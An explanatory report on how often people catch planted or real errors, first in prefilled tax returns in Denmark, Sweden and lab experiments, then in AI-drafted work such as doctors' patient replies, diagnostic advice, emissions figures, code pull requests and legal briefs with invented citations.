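The evidence so far concerns whether taxpayers add something that is missing. There is much less evidence on whether they notice a wrong figure the agency has already entered, and no study appears to directly measure how often they do in Denmark or Sweden. The agencies know what each return contained before and after the taxpayer reviewed it, but to calculate a detection rate they would also need the correct figures. Those would have to come from sources such as payslips and bank statements, not from the reports used to fill in the return.

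The commuting deduction that the Danish agency calculated for 2006 would have been a good test, because the method was unlikely to suit people who moved or changed jobs. If a teacher moved on 1 July from a flat 5 km from her school to a house 30 km away, and the agency used her December address, she would get a full year's deduction, twice what she was owed. A colleague who moved the opposite way would get nothing, though she was owed half a year's deduction.

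The colleague has a good reason to correct the figure, but the teacher would pay more tax if she did. Even if the agency had counted every correction, it would have learned mostly about errors that cost taxpayers money. The OECD's acceptance rate of 72% for that year doesn't show how many errors went uncorrected, because it includes both commuters whose figure was right and commuters like the teacher, who might have noticed the mistake and kept quiet.

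The calculated deduction had the clear advantage that a commuter who never looked at her notice still got some deduction. Now that Danes have to enter their commute themselves again, those who do nothing get none. The deduction for a long commute is worth more than the one for a small gift to charity, so a larger share of people probably remember to claim it, but the Danish and Finnish studies both suggest that some will not.

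Sweden now has a comparable problem with interest on loans. Until 2024, Swedes could generally deduct interest whether or not the loan was secured. According to Skatteverket, they can deduct only half the interest on unsecured loans, such as personal loans and credit card debt, for 2025, and none of it from 2026. A nurse who paid 10,000 kronor in interest on a personal loan in 2025 can deduct 5,000, which normally saves her 1,500 kronor in tax. If her prefilled return listed the full 10,000 as deductible and she approved it, she would pay 1,500 kronor too little.

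Lenders report the interest and the agency fills it in, but whether a loan qualifies can depend on facts the lender may not know. For example, interest on a car loan is fully deductible only if the car is registered to the borrower or to someone who took out the loan with her. If she sells the car but keeps the loan, the loan no longer counts as secured. The bank may still think it is secured, and she has no financial reason to point out the mistake.

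Other interest may be missing altogether. If the nurse borrowed from her brother, he probably didn't report the interest to the agency. She has to add it herself, along with his name and national identity number. For 2025 she can deduct half of the interest, so she pays more tax if she forgets to add it.

A taxpayer may also need to change a prefilled figure that is accurate. Skatteverket gives the example of Irene and Jonas, who paid 100,000 kronor in interest on a joint mortgage. Their returns show 50,000 each, as the bank reported. But Jonas owes too little tax to benefit from his half, so they move it to Irene's return, and each has to change the figure. If they had both approved the returns unchanged, they could have lost up to 15,000 kronor. Comparing the returns with the bank's statement would not have revealed the problem, because the figures matched.

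Even a simple wage figure takes some work to check. Skatteverket tells taxpayers in its *Svar på vanliga frågor* to compare the return with the statements they received each time they were paid. Most people no longer get a separate annual income statement, because employers now report wages to the agency every month. The nurse in Uppsala can look up those monthly reports online, but the figure on her return comes from them, so any mistake her employer made would appear in both. To find out whether her employer reported the right amount, she has to add up a year of payslips.

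## What happens when researchers plant a mistake in the form?

Unlike a tax agency, researchers running an experiment know the right figure for every form, because they invent the income or pay it themselves. They can enter a wrong figure and count how many people correct it.

Fonseca and Grimshaw (2015) point out in *Does Using Behavioural Prompts in Pre-Populated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* that deliberately entering wrong values in real tax returns would raise serious legal and moral questions. The two University of Exeter researchers instead invented a taxpayer and paid people to file her return. They describe the same experiment again in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2017).

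### An invented taxpayer

A group of 554 UK taxpayers completed the return online in early 2015. All of them worked full time or for themselves. Each received the same profile of a taxpayer with two freelance payments, of 25,200 and 27,100, which made her self-employment income 52,300. She had also spent 2,500 on travel to work and received 20,000 in rent from a flat. Participants set the cost of letting the flat by rolling a die and multiplying the result by 2,000. All amounts were in an experimental currency, with 1,000 units worth 50 pence.

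Participants kept the taxpayer's income minus 40% tax, and earned £29.62 on average for about 22 minutes' work. They could earn up to £13.56 more by cheating. The chance of an audit was never above 10%, and anyone caught paid the missing tax plus a 50% penalty. Hiding 10,000 of income saved 4,000 in tax and risked a 2,000 penalty, so a participant who cared only about money would have cheated.

Each participant saw one of seven versions of the form. Only the field for self-employment income differed, and participants had to fill in the other three fields themselves:

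| Version of the form | Self-employment income on the form | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | none | 80 |
| Correct | 52,300 | 88 |
| Too high | 77,500 (one payment counted twice) | 83 |
| Too low | 25,200 (one payment missing) | 82 |
| Too low, locked field | 25,200 | 77 |
| Too low, standing message | 25,200 | 69 |
| Too low, triggered message | 25,200 | 75 |

The form listed the payments that made up the prefilled total, so a participant could see that one appeared twice or was missing. The instructions also warned that prefilled values might not be accurate.

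Correctly prefilling the income field raised the share of participants who entered the right income to 99%, from 75% when the field was blank. But the share whose whole return was correct rose only from just over two-thirds to 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who wanted to cheat could still do so in other fields.

### When the error costs the taxpayer money

The version with too high a figure is the cleaner test of whether people pay attention, because anyone who noticed the mistake had a good reason to correct it, while someone who noticed too low a figure had a reason to leave it alone. Accepting the high figure meant paying tax on 25,200 of income that didn't exist, which cost about £5 at the experiment's rates (Fonseca and Grimshaw put it at £4.50). The instructions made clear that participants could not gain anything by declaring too much.

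Even so, 35 of the 83 participants, or 42%, declared more than they should have. Only four of the 80 people with a blank form did. Twenty-eight of the 35 had left the wrong figure untouched, and the other seven had changed it but still declared too much overall.

About five more people kept the wrong figure but did not overpay, because they understated their income or exaggerated their expenses elsewhere on the form. In all, about 40% of the group accepted a figure that was almost 50% higher than the true one. Roughly half entered the right figure.

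Almost everybody kept the figure when it was right, and about half caught the error when it was wrong. That is much better than rubber-stamping, but it is a low detection rate for an error this large on a form with only four fields.

The 28 people who left the error untouched and overpaid do not seem to have rushed. They took 139 seconds on average, about as long as people who filled in the correct version honestly. Three of the fields were blank, so they had to consult the taxpayer's profile, and most seem to have copied the missing figures accurately. But they did not check the prefilled field against the profile. This differs from the Finnish result, where people with prefilled returns were less likely to add what was missing.

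### When the error saves the taxpayer money

When the prefilled income was too low, 43 of the 82 participants, or 52%, declared too little, compared with 28% of those with a blank form. Fonseca and Grimshaw divide the 43 by what they did:

- 15 left the wrong figure alone and filled in the rest honestly.
- 12 left it alone and also cheated in other fields.
- 16 changed the prefilled figure but still declared too little.

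The 15 who were otherwise honest could have missed the error, trusted the figure or knowingly taken the money, and their returns don't show which. The other 28 acted more deliberately, which is why Fonseca and Grimshaw conclude that active choice explained most of the underreporting.

About 15% of the group corrected only part of the error, replacing 25,200 with a larger amount that was still below 52,300. They had evidently seen that the figure was wrong, and used the correction to give themselves a smaller tax cut than they would have got by leaving it unchanged.

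Comparing the two kinds of error shows roughly how much opportunism mattered. 33% kept the low figure (27 of 82) and about 40% kept the high one. If people had left errors alone mainly for profit, they would have kept the low figure much more often than the high one. Inattention, or reluctance to change an official figure, could therefore account for most of the untouched errors in both groups, but it can't explain all of them. Nearly half of those who kept the low figure also cheated elsewhere on the form, compared with only about five of the 33 or so who kept the high one.

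### People who had earned the money themselves

Other researchers found that people noticed nearly all the planted errors. *Experimental Studies on Tax Compliance Behavior*, Müller's 2019 doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne, describes a laboratory experiment that she ran with Martin Fochmann and Michael Overesch. The 213 participants first did six rounds of a task for money. They then filed a tax return with one income field for each round. The form was blank, correctly prefilled, or prefilled with errors in some randomly chosen fields.

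Participants changed more than 90% of the wrong values. They nearly always lowered a figure that was too high, but they raised one that was too low only if the error was large.

Participants who changed a wrong figure did not always correct it fully, however. When the prefilled income was too low, participants declared about the same share of their income as people with blank forms. When it was correct, they declared a share 15.5 percentage points higher than people with blank forms. Many of those who raised a low figure must therefore still have declared too little, as 15% did in the British experiment. Participants noticed almost every error but fully corrected well below 90% of them.

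Müller repeated the test with 158 participants and half-prefilled forms, some of which contained errors in both directions. How people treated a wrong value again depended on its size and whether it helped or hurt them, regardless of the rest of the form.

The most likely reason the results differ is that Müller's participants had just earned the income on the form, while Fonseca and Grimshaw's had read about a stranger's income. Müller's form was also simpler, since each field matched one round and nobody had to add two payments to find the right total. And Müller's participants worked in a laboratory, while Fonseca and Grimshaw's were presumably at home with other things to do.

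### Where the experiments agree

Wilco van Dijk and his colleagues in the Netherlands also compared all four kinds of form. *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, a summary from the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, reports that people were most likely to comply when the return was correctly prefilled. They were less likely to comply when it was blank, less likely still when it overstated the tax, and least likely when it understated the tax.

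Bruner, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Tax Reporting Behavior*, tested a wrong deduction instead of a wrong income figure. In their experiment, 383 students at two American universities each filed returns over 20 paid rounds. The tax agency already knew about part of their income, which was "on the record", but not the rest. In some sessions the agency prefilled the recorded income and a standard deduction, and the deduction had a 25% chance of being wrong.

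When the agency mistakenly prefilled too large a deduction, the students hid more of their unrecorded income, and their total underreporting rose. The prefilled amount had no significant effect on how much they overclaimed on the deduction itself. Inattention doesn't explain the increase in hidden income, because a student who missed the error would have had no reason to change what she reported elsewhere. The students may have inferred that the agency knew little about them, or may have felt that its mistake excused their own underreporting.

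In the United States, *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* (Doxey, Lawson and Stinson, 2021) describes two online experiments on income that is missing because nobody reports it, such as cash tips. People complied less with a prefilled return that left such income out than with a return they completed themselves. They complied more when the prefilled return included an estimate of the income.

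The table compares each kind of prefilled form with a blank one:

| Experiment | Correct figure | Error that raises the tax | Error that lowers the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and Grimshaw | More correct entries in that field | Fewer correct returns | Fewer correct returns |
| Van Dijk, in NIAS | Higher compliance | Lower compliance | Lowest compliance |
| Müller, first experiment | Higher compliance | Higher compliance | No difference |
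| Bruner and colleagues | No significant overall effect | No significant overall effect | More underreporting |
| Doxey and colleagues | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Lower compliance when income is missing |

An error in the taxpayer's favor did not lead to more honest returns than a blank form in any of these experiments. The results for errors that raise the tax are less consistent. Müller's participants caught nearly all of these errors, while many of the British participants paid too much.

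Correct prefilling usually helped. Fochmann, Hechtner and colleagues (2021), in *Combating overreporting of deductions in tax returns*, found that it also reduced evasion when the prefilled items were deductions. When they disallowed one deduction, people exaggerated the others instead. That may be why correct prefilling in the British experiment made one field almost perfect but improved the return as a whole much less.

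### How reliable does prefilling have to be?

Fonseca and Grimshaw conclude that prefilling is worthwhile only if the information is highly reliable, but their results leave room for less reliable information. Participants declared an average taxable income of 58,629 with a blank form, 61,936 with a correctly prefilled one and 49,456 with one prefilled too low. Compared with the blank form, the correct one may therefore be credited with an increase of 3,307 and the incorrect one with a decrease of 9,173. At these rates, prefilling raises the total declared as long as fewer than about 26% of forms contain such an error (3,307 ÷ (3,307 + 9,173)).

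Prefilled figures can be even less accurate and still help if the aim is only to get the right figure into the field. About half of participants entered the right income when the prefilled figure was wrong, compared with 75% when the field was blank and 99% when the prefilled figure was right. At those rates, prefilling produces more correct entries than a blank field unless about half or more of the prefilled figures are wrong.

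Real prefilled returns should easily meet both standards. Müller quotes a 2017 British newspaper report in which experts expected one in ten returns prefilled with the UK tax agency's data to contain errors. Most of those errors would presumably be smaller than the planted ones.

These averages do not show who overpaid, however. When the prefilled figure was too high, participants declared 67,711 on average, more than with any other version. A tax agency that looked only at revenue would count this as a success, although much of the extra money came from people who paid tax on income they never received.

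### Why people leave a wrong figure alone

Inertia is the simplest explanation. People often keep what they have because changing it takes effort or thought. If inertia is strong, people should keep a wrong figure whether it helps or hurts them, and the British participants kept both kinds of error at similar rates. They also kept errors more often when correcting them took an extra click.

But inertia can't be very strong, since Müller's participants overcame it more than nine times in ten. Prefilling also didn't save the British participants time on average, although Fonseca and Grimshaw had expected it to. The two researchers conclude that only a minority of participants simply accepted whatever figure they found.

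For that minority, not checking may have been sensible. Suppose it takes one minute to compare the figure with the profile, and a participant values her time at £15 an hour. The check costs her 25 pence of time and can save her about £5, so it is worth doing only if she thinks more than 5% of prefilled figures are wrong in this way. She could learn from the instructions that errors were possible, but not how common they were.

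People may also read a default as advice. A diner who sees a suggested tip of 12% on the bill may take it as the proper amount, and a taxpayer may assume that the agency knows her income better than she does. This would explain why some participants accepted a figure that cost them money, and why some kept the high figure but exaggerated their expenses. At least some of those who exaggerated had probably noticed the mistake, and they made up for it in another field instead of overwriting the agency's number. Fonseca and Grimshaw suggest that people may have trusted the agency, or feared that changing its figure would lead to an audit.

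The experiment can't separate trust from inertia, because it did not measure how far participants trusted the agency. Fonseca and Grimshaw had predicted that an inflated figure would have the opposite effect, making the agency look incompetent or hostile and so encouraging people to cheat. But the share of people who declared too little did not rise when the figure was too high. Something like the predicted effect may have occurred in Bruner's experiment, but only when the agency's mistake was in the student's favor.

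Unlike inertia and trust, omission bias depends on who gains from the error. It is the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful act. Most people would feel worse about taking a £10 note from a till than about keeping quiet when a cashier gave them £10 too much in change. Typing a false income into a blank field is like taking the note, and leaving a prefilled figure that is too low is like keeping the change.

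Several results fit this explanation. More people underreported with a low prefilled figure than with a blank field, and Müller's participants did not correct small errors in their favor. Doxey and colleagues explain the effect of missing tips in the same way. Fochmann, Müller and Overesch apply a similar idea to correctly prefilled forms in *Less cheating?* (2018). To cheat on such a form, a person has to delete a true figure and type in a false one, which may feel worse than entering a false figure in an empty box.

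Other results count against omission bias. Of the 43 British participants who underreported on the low form, 28 had entered at least one false figure themselves, so those 28 were not avoiding active dishonesty. In Müller's experiment, people cheated no more with a low prefilled figure than with a blank form, although the low figure gave them a passive way to do it. If people keep a low figure because it lets them do wrong passively, making them actively confirm it should deter many of them, but neither Fonseca and Grimshaw nor van Dijk found that it did.

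The partial corrections may also be due to anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to the first number they see. Someone who starts from 25,200 may feel fairly honest after raising it to 40,000, while someone with a blank field has no such starting point.

### Locks, messages and confirmations

Fonseca and Grimshaw tried three ways to get people to correct the low figure. One was to lock the field, so that participants had to click a box before they could edit the figure and click again to confirm the new one. With the lock, the share who kept the wrong figure rose from about a third to almost half, and significantly fewer returns were correct overall. The lock made it harder to correct the figure but no harder to accept it. Sweden creates the same imbalance by requiring taxpayers to have an electronic ID to change a figure online, but not to approve the return.

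In another version, a message stayed on the screen throughout, saying that most people in the taxpayer's circumstances declared more than 40,000 and that lower amounts were more likely to lead to an audit. Participants had to tick a box to continue. The message had no measurable effect on how many returns were correct. It mainly slowed down honest participants, as those who filed correctly took over 90 seconds longer than those without the message.

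The same message worked better when it appeared only after a participant had entered or accepted less than 40,000. The share who put the right income in the field was about 20 percentage points higher than without a message. Average declared income rose from 49,456 to 55,660, close to the level with a blank form. But the share of returns that were correct in every field did not rise significantly.

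The evidence that the lock and the triggered message affected accuracy is fairly weak. If neither had any effect, differences this large would still occur by chance about one time in twenty, and Fonseca and Grimshaw made many comparisons. The evidence that the triggered message raised declared income is somewhat stronger, since a rise that large would occur by chance about one time in forty if the message had no effect.

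It is also unclear which part of the message worked, because it combined a fact about other people with a warning about audits. The message relied on a threshold between the wrong figure and the right one. A real agency that knew a taxpayer had earned more than 40,000 would not have entered 25,200. It would have to work out a plausible range from other information, such as last year's return or the incomes of people in similar jobs, and Fonseca and Grimshaw acknowledge that this would be difficult.

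Van Dijk and his colleagues asked some participants to confirm that each amount was accurate. According to NIAS, this increased compliance only on returns that overstated the tax. That makes sense if confirmation mainly prompts people to check the amounts. Someone who discovers she is about to overpay has a reason to correct the mistake, but someone who has already noticed a mistake in her favor can still confirm the amount and keep the money.

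This complicates the comparison between the two kinds of error in the British experiment. If most people who keep a low figure have missed the error, confirming each line should help them too. It didn't, which suggests that many of van Dijk's participants knew the figure was too low. Fonseca and Grimshaw tested their lock and messages only on low figures, so they may have missed an effect on people who wanted to get the figure right.

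### From an invented taxpayer to a real one

The British participants had no memory of the income they were checking. The nurse in Odense remembers hers, and if her notice overstated it by half, she would probably see the error without looking at a payslip. She would also have far more than £5 to lose. The British experiment therefore probably understates how many real taxpayers would find large errors that cost them money, and Müller's results support this.

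The experiment may overstate how many small errors taxpayers would find. Participants had the right answer in the profile and only needed to add two numbers. A nurse whose employer had reported one night shift twice would have to add up a year of payslips to discover the mistake, and an error that small would not look odd.

Wrong figures were also much more common in the experiments than they are in real wage reports. In Bruner's experiment, a quarter of the deductions the agency prefilled were wrong, and the students had 20 rounds to learn this. Fonseca and Grimshaw's participants had a short practice and then saw a single form that counted for money. Neither experiment tested how people respond to a wrong form after ten correct ones in a row, which is closer to a Danish or Swedish employee's situation.

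The British participants had to open the form, fill in three fields and submit it, so the wrong figure at least appeared on everyone's screen. Under Denmark's silent acceptance, taxpayers can file by doing nothing, so those who never open their notice have no chance of finding an error, however obvious.

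## How often do professionals catch errors in AI-drafted work?

Researchers have also given people AI output containing known errors and counted how many they caught. Twenty doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients let through two-thirds of the faulty ones on average. In other experiments, reviewers caught from under a third to more than four-fifths of the errors, depending in large part on what they had to notice.

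### Following a wrong draft and missing what it leaves out

The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the output doesn't mention it.

The British participants who kept an inflated income figure made errors of commission, while the Danes who forgot to add their gifts to charity made errors of omission.

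Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies the distinction to legal drafting. If an AI system invents a court case, the lawyer can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. If the system leaves out a decisive precedent, she has nothing to look up, and Williams argues that she can find the gap only by redoing the research. That is a little too strong. Checking the draft line by line won't reveal the omission, but a lawyer who knows the field may remember the precedent, just as a nurse knows that she drives to work.

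*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that human-factors researchers in aviation first described automation bias and that medical researchers later found it in doctors who used decision-support software. The review's clearest example is an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

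### Doctors' replies to patients

In an experiment published in 2025, Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the replies contained an error. The doctors could edit every reply before "sending" it, and the researchers then checked whether the errors were still there.

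Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors:

- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, so the average doctor sent between two and three faulty replies out of 18. Only one doctor corrected all four faulty drafts, and each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors.

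Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent any given faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed the error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting it. A clinic that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have misjudged those doctors.

The experiment covered both forms of automation bias. The doctors could have caught the errors in the drug name and the vaccination advice by checking the draft. To catch the other two errors, they had to read the patient's message and recognize an emergency that the draft didn't mention. Five of the 20 doctors caught the ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any one of the other errors. With so few doctors, that gap is too small to show that omissions are harder to find.

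Neither summary gives figures for doctors who wrote their own replies. Some would presumably have missed the blood clot without an AI draft, so the 67% of faulty drafts that got through can't all count as harm caused by AI drafting.

Doctors in real clinics seem much less willing to send a draft unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used.

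Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a comparison of AI-generated replies with doctors' real ones, based on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), the AI replies often missed clinical context and could add to the doctor's editing work.

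So these doctors were not rubber-stamping the drafts. But the pilots couldn't measure how often doctors caught errors, because nobody knew in advance which drafts were wrong. The experiment also shows that a doctor can rewrite a reply without fixing its most serious fault.

### Doctors with a wrong diagnosis in front of them

Qazi and colleagues tested errors of commission in a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

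Graders scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. The doctor's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got the same good advice. If the doctors with faulty advice did as well as the others on those three, they must have correctly diagnosed about 62% of the three cases where their advice was wrong, or 54% using the trial's adjusted estimate of the difference. By either estimate, in more than half of those cases they either noticed the advice was wrong or never relied on it.

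The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice. It had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' answers before and after they saw an AI system's answer. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

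Overall, the doctors got 70.8% of the questions right on their own and 82.6% with the AI system's answers. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse.

The doctors did worse when the system was wrong, which the published counts imply happened in 92 of the 736 decisions. Their first answer had been right in 48 of the 92 (52%), and they kept it in 31 of those cases and gave it up in 17. In the other 44, their first answer was wrong and so was their final one. Wrong advice therefore cut their accuracy on these questions from 52% to 34%. The 34% is close to the detection rate in the experiment on patient messages, but this study also recorded the doctors' answers before they saw the advice. Of the 61 wrong final answers, 44 (72%) had already been wrong at that point.

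The sources made a large difference. Doctors who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Those who gave up the right answer in the second group had looked at the evidence, and it misled them. Questions where the wrong answer came with convincing sources may also have been harder, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

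Trusting the sources still helped on average. When a doctor was wrong and the system was right, she switched to the right answer in 93 of the 121 cases where she thought a source supported it, and in 17 of the 50 where she didn't. But any of these doctors could have checked the sources carefully before approving an answer and still been wrong.

### When correcting takes more work than accepting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates automation bias with an experiment on 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results, which are less one-sided.

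The participants were American crowdworkers, not professionals. Each checked ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as correct "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen them, and four of the seven that counted toward the results were wrong.

Participants caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two digits in the wrong order, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the right place in the table but didn't count under the rules they had been given.

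The last kind of error resembles the car loan example, in which the bank reports the interest accurately but the borrower may no longer deduct all of it. Because the draft matches its source, comparing the two doesn't reveal the mistake, and the reviewer has to know the rule and apply it.

Participants also rejected correct figures. To judge one table, they had to know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The figure was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. A manager who measured vigilance by the number of corrections would have rated the other 79% as more vigilant, even though they were wrong.

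Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI system's. As Beck and colleagues had expected, this group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. But it also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to change figures, which prevented about as many mistakes as it caused. This reluctance would still be a problem for an employer whose priority is catching the AI system's errors.

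Other changes to the task had no clear effect. Half the participants saw three wrong figures at the start and half saw three right ones, but the two groups did equally well afterward. Three examples may be too few to affect trust. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help either, but it was only 75 pence.

Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more. Those who had expressed doubts about it in an earlier survey missed fewer errors than those who liked it. They also rejected more correct figures, but they were still more accurate overall.

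Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested people who knew more about the task. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI system's ratings in view. The researchers had changed some of the AI ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale, producing 26 usable errors. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that some ratings had been changed deliberately.

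The reviewers caught 29% of the smallest errors, 41% of the medium ones and 55% of the largest. Most of the errors were unfair criticism, which a reviewer could reject by looking at the video. In nine cases the AI rating was too generous, so the reviewer had to find a weakness that the system had missed.

The unaltered ratings seemed to help the reviewers. When they could see these ratings, the average gap between their own scores and the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI system's comments, which may have influenced those scores and so explain some of the improvement.

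### Reviewing code

Software developers have reviewed each other's work for decades. A developer proposes a change to a program in a pull request, and a colleague approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. AI agents now submit pull requests too, so there is a large public record of how people review AI-written changes.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code, over about seven months in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They asked for changes half as often, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

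Well over half of the reviews ended without an approval even in the later period, so these developers were much more demanding than Danish taxpayers. But Yu and colleagues think the developers were getting less careful, and point out that the pull requests did not get smaller. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

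Like a rising acceptance rate for tax returns, the drop in comments could mean either that reviewers were catching a smaller share of the errors or that there were fewer errors to catch. Yu and colleagues treat it as a sign of less inspection. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would have approved more code while still inspecting it as closely. But better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. All four of the agents they compared received updates in 2025, and developers may also have learned which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues had no measure of defects, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out an improvement in the code.

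Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they demand more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for one written by a person. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept all eight types of change without further explanation when the code was AI-written, even if it had passed its automated tests.

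Professionals may be less strict in practice. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. The reviewers looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed the same. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

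Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Telling them that an AI system had written it made no clear difference. Developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was complex. In another experiment, with 28 students, those who knew that code came from an AI system put more effort into checking it and did somewhat better. Telling reviewers that AI wrote the work therefore seems to be a weak and unreliable way to help them catch more errors.

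AI-written reviews can also cause human reviewers to miss problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers started from an AI-written review. They found more minor problems than developers without one, but they did not find a larger number of serious problems or save time. The AI review had drawn their attention to the problems it listed.

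### Invented citations in court

Nobody has measured how often lawyers catch errors in AI-drafted documents, according to Williams. The best-known evidence comes from cases in which lawyers missed errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers who had cited fictitious cases produced by ChatGPT. A brief in a case involving Lindell contained nearly thirty defective citations, including invented cases and misquotations, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026).

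In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm had a written policy that required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented material. The court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI tools.

Anyone can discover that a case is invented by briefly searching a legal database. The lawyers presumably didn't search, which makes these the clearest examples of rubber-stamping among professionals.

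But they don't show how common it is. Williams cites a database of more than 2,293 such incidents, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, a number that has grown every year. To calculate a detection rate from these counts, researchers would also need to know how many AI drafts contained an invented citation that a lawyer removed before filing, but courts don't see those drafts.

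The count may also be rising because AI drafting has become more common, rather than because lawyers have become more careless. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints that Williams cites, a detection program flagged text as AI-written in about 1% of complaints from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. Incidents could multiply with that increase even if lawyers caught a larger share of the errors.

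The cases also almost all involve errors of commission, because those are the errors that opponents and judges can prove. But a New York judge whom Williams cites identified a major problem of omission, which is that AI-written filings ignore binding appellate decisions. A brief that omits such a decision may simply lose without being added to a database.

Reviewers miss legal errors without AI too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) includes an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default. In 4% of the cases, the filings had a defect so serious that the court should not have granted the judgment, and in 32% they had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. Any detection rate for AI drafts needs a baseline like this, because human drafts may also be poorly checked.

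There seems to be no comparable experiment on accountants, although their work is the closest professional equivalent to checking a tax return.

### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Experiments on crowdworkers may exaggerate the problem, because crowdworkers have little reason to care whether an emissions figure is right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this view. Of the studies it covers on AI systems that explain their recommendations, nine found automation bias and four did not.

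Five of the nine studies that found bias recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments, and gave them tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Three others tested experts on work like their own and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on such work. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the recommendations properly.

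That can't be the whole explanation. The doctors who reviewed replies to patients do that task every week, and they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The doctors in Pakistan had training in both medicine and AI, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. The very experienced radiologists did better than their junior colleagues but rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

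All of these experts knew, or could have guessed, that their mistakes would not harm a patient. They may read more carefully at work, where mistakes can cause harm, but they also have less time to do so.

In the dermatology results, when doctors were given wrong advice, those who had already worked out the right answer kept it about two times in three, but those who had started with a wrong answer never found the right one. This suggests that an expert is a good check on an AI draft when she could have done the work correctly herself and has thought about it before she approves the draft. Many reviewers read the AI draft before they think the work through themselves.

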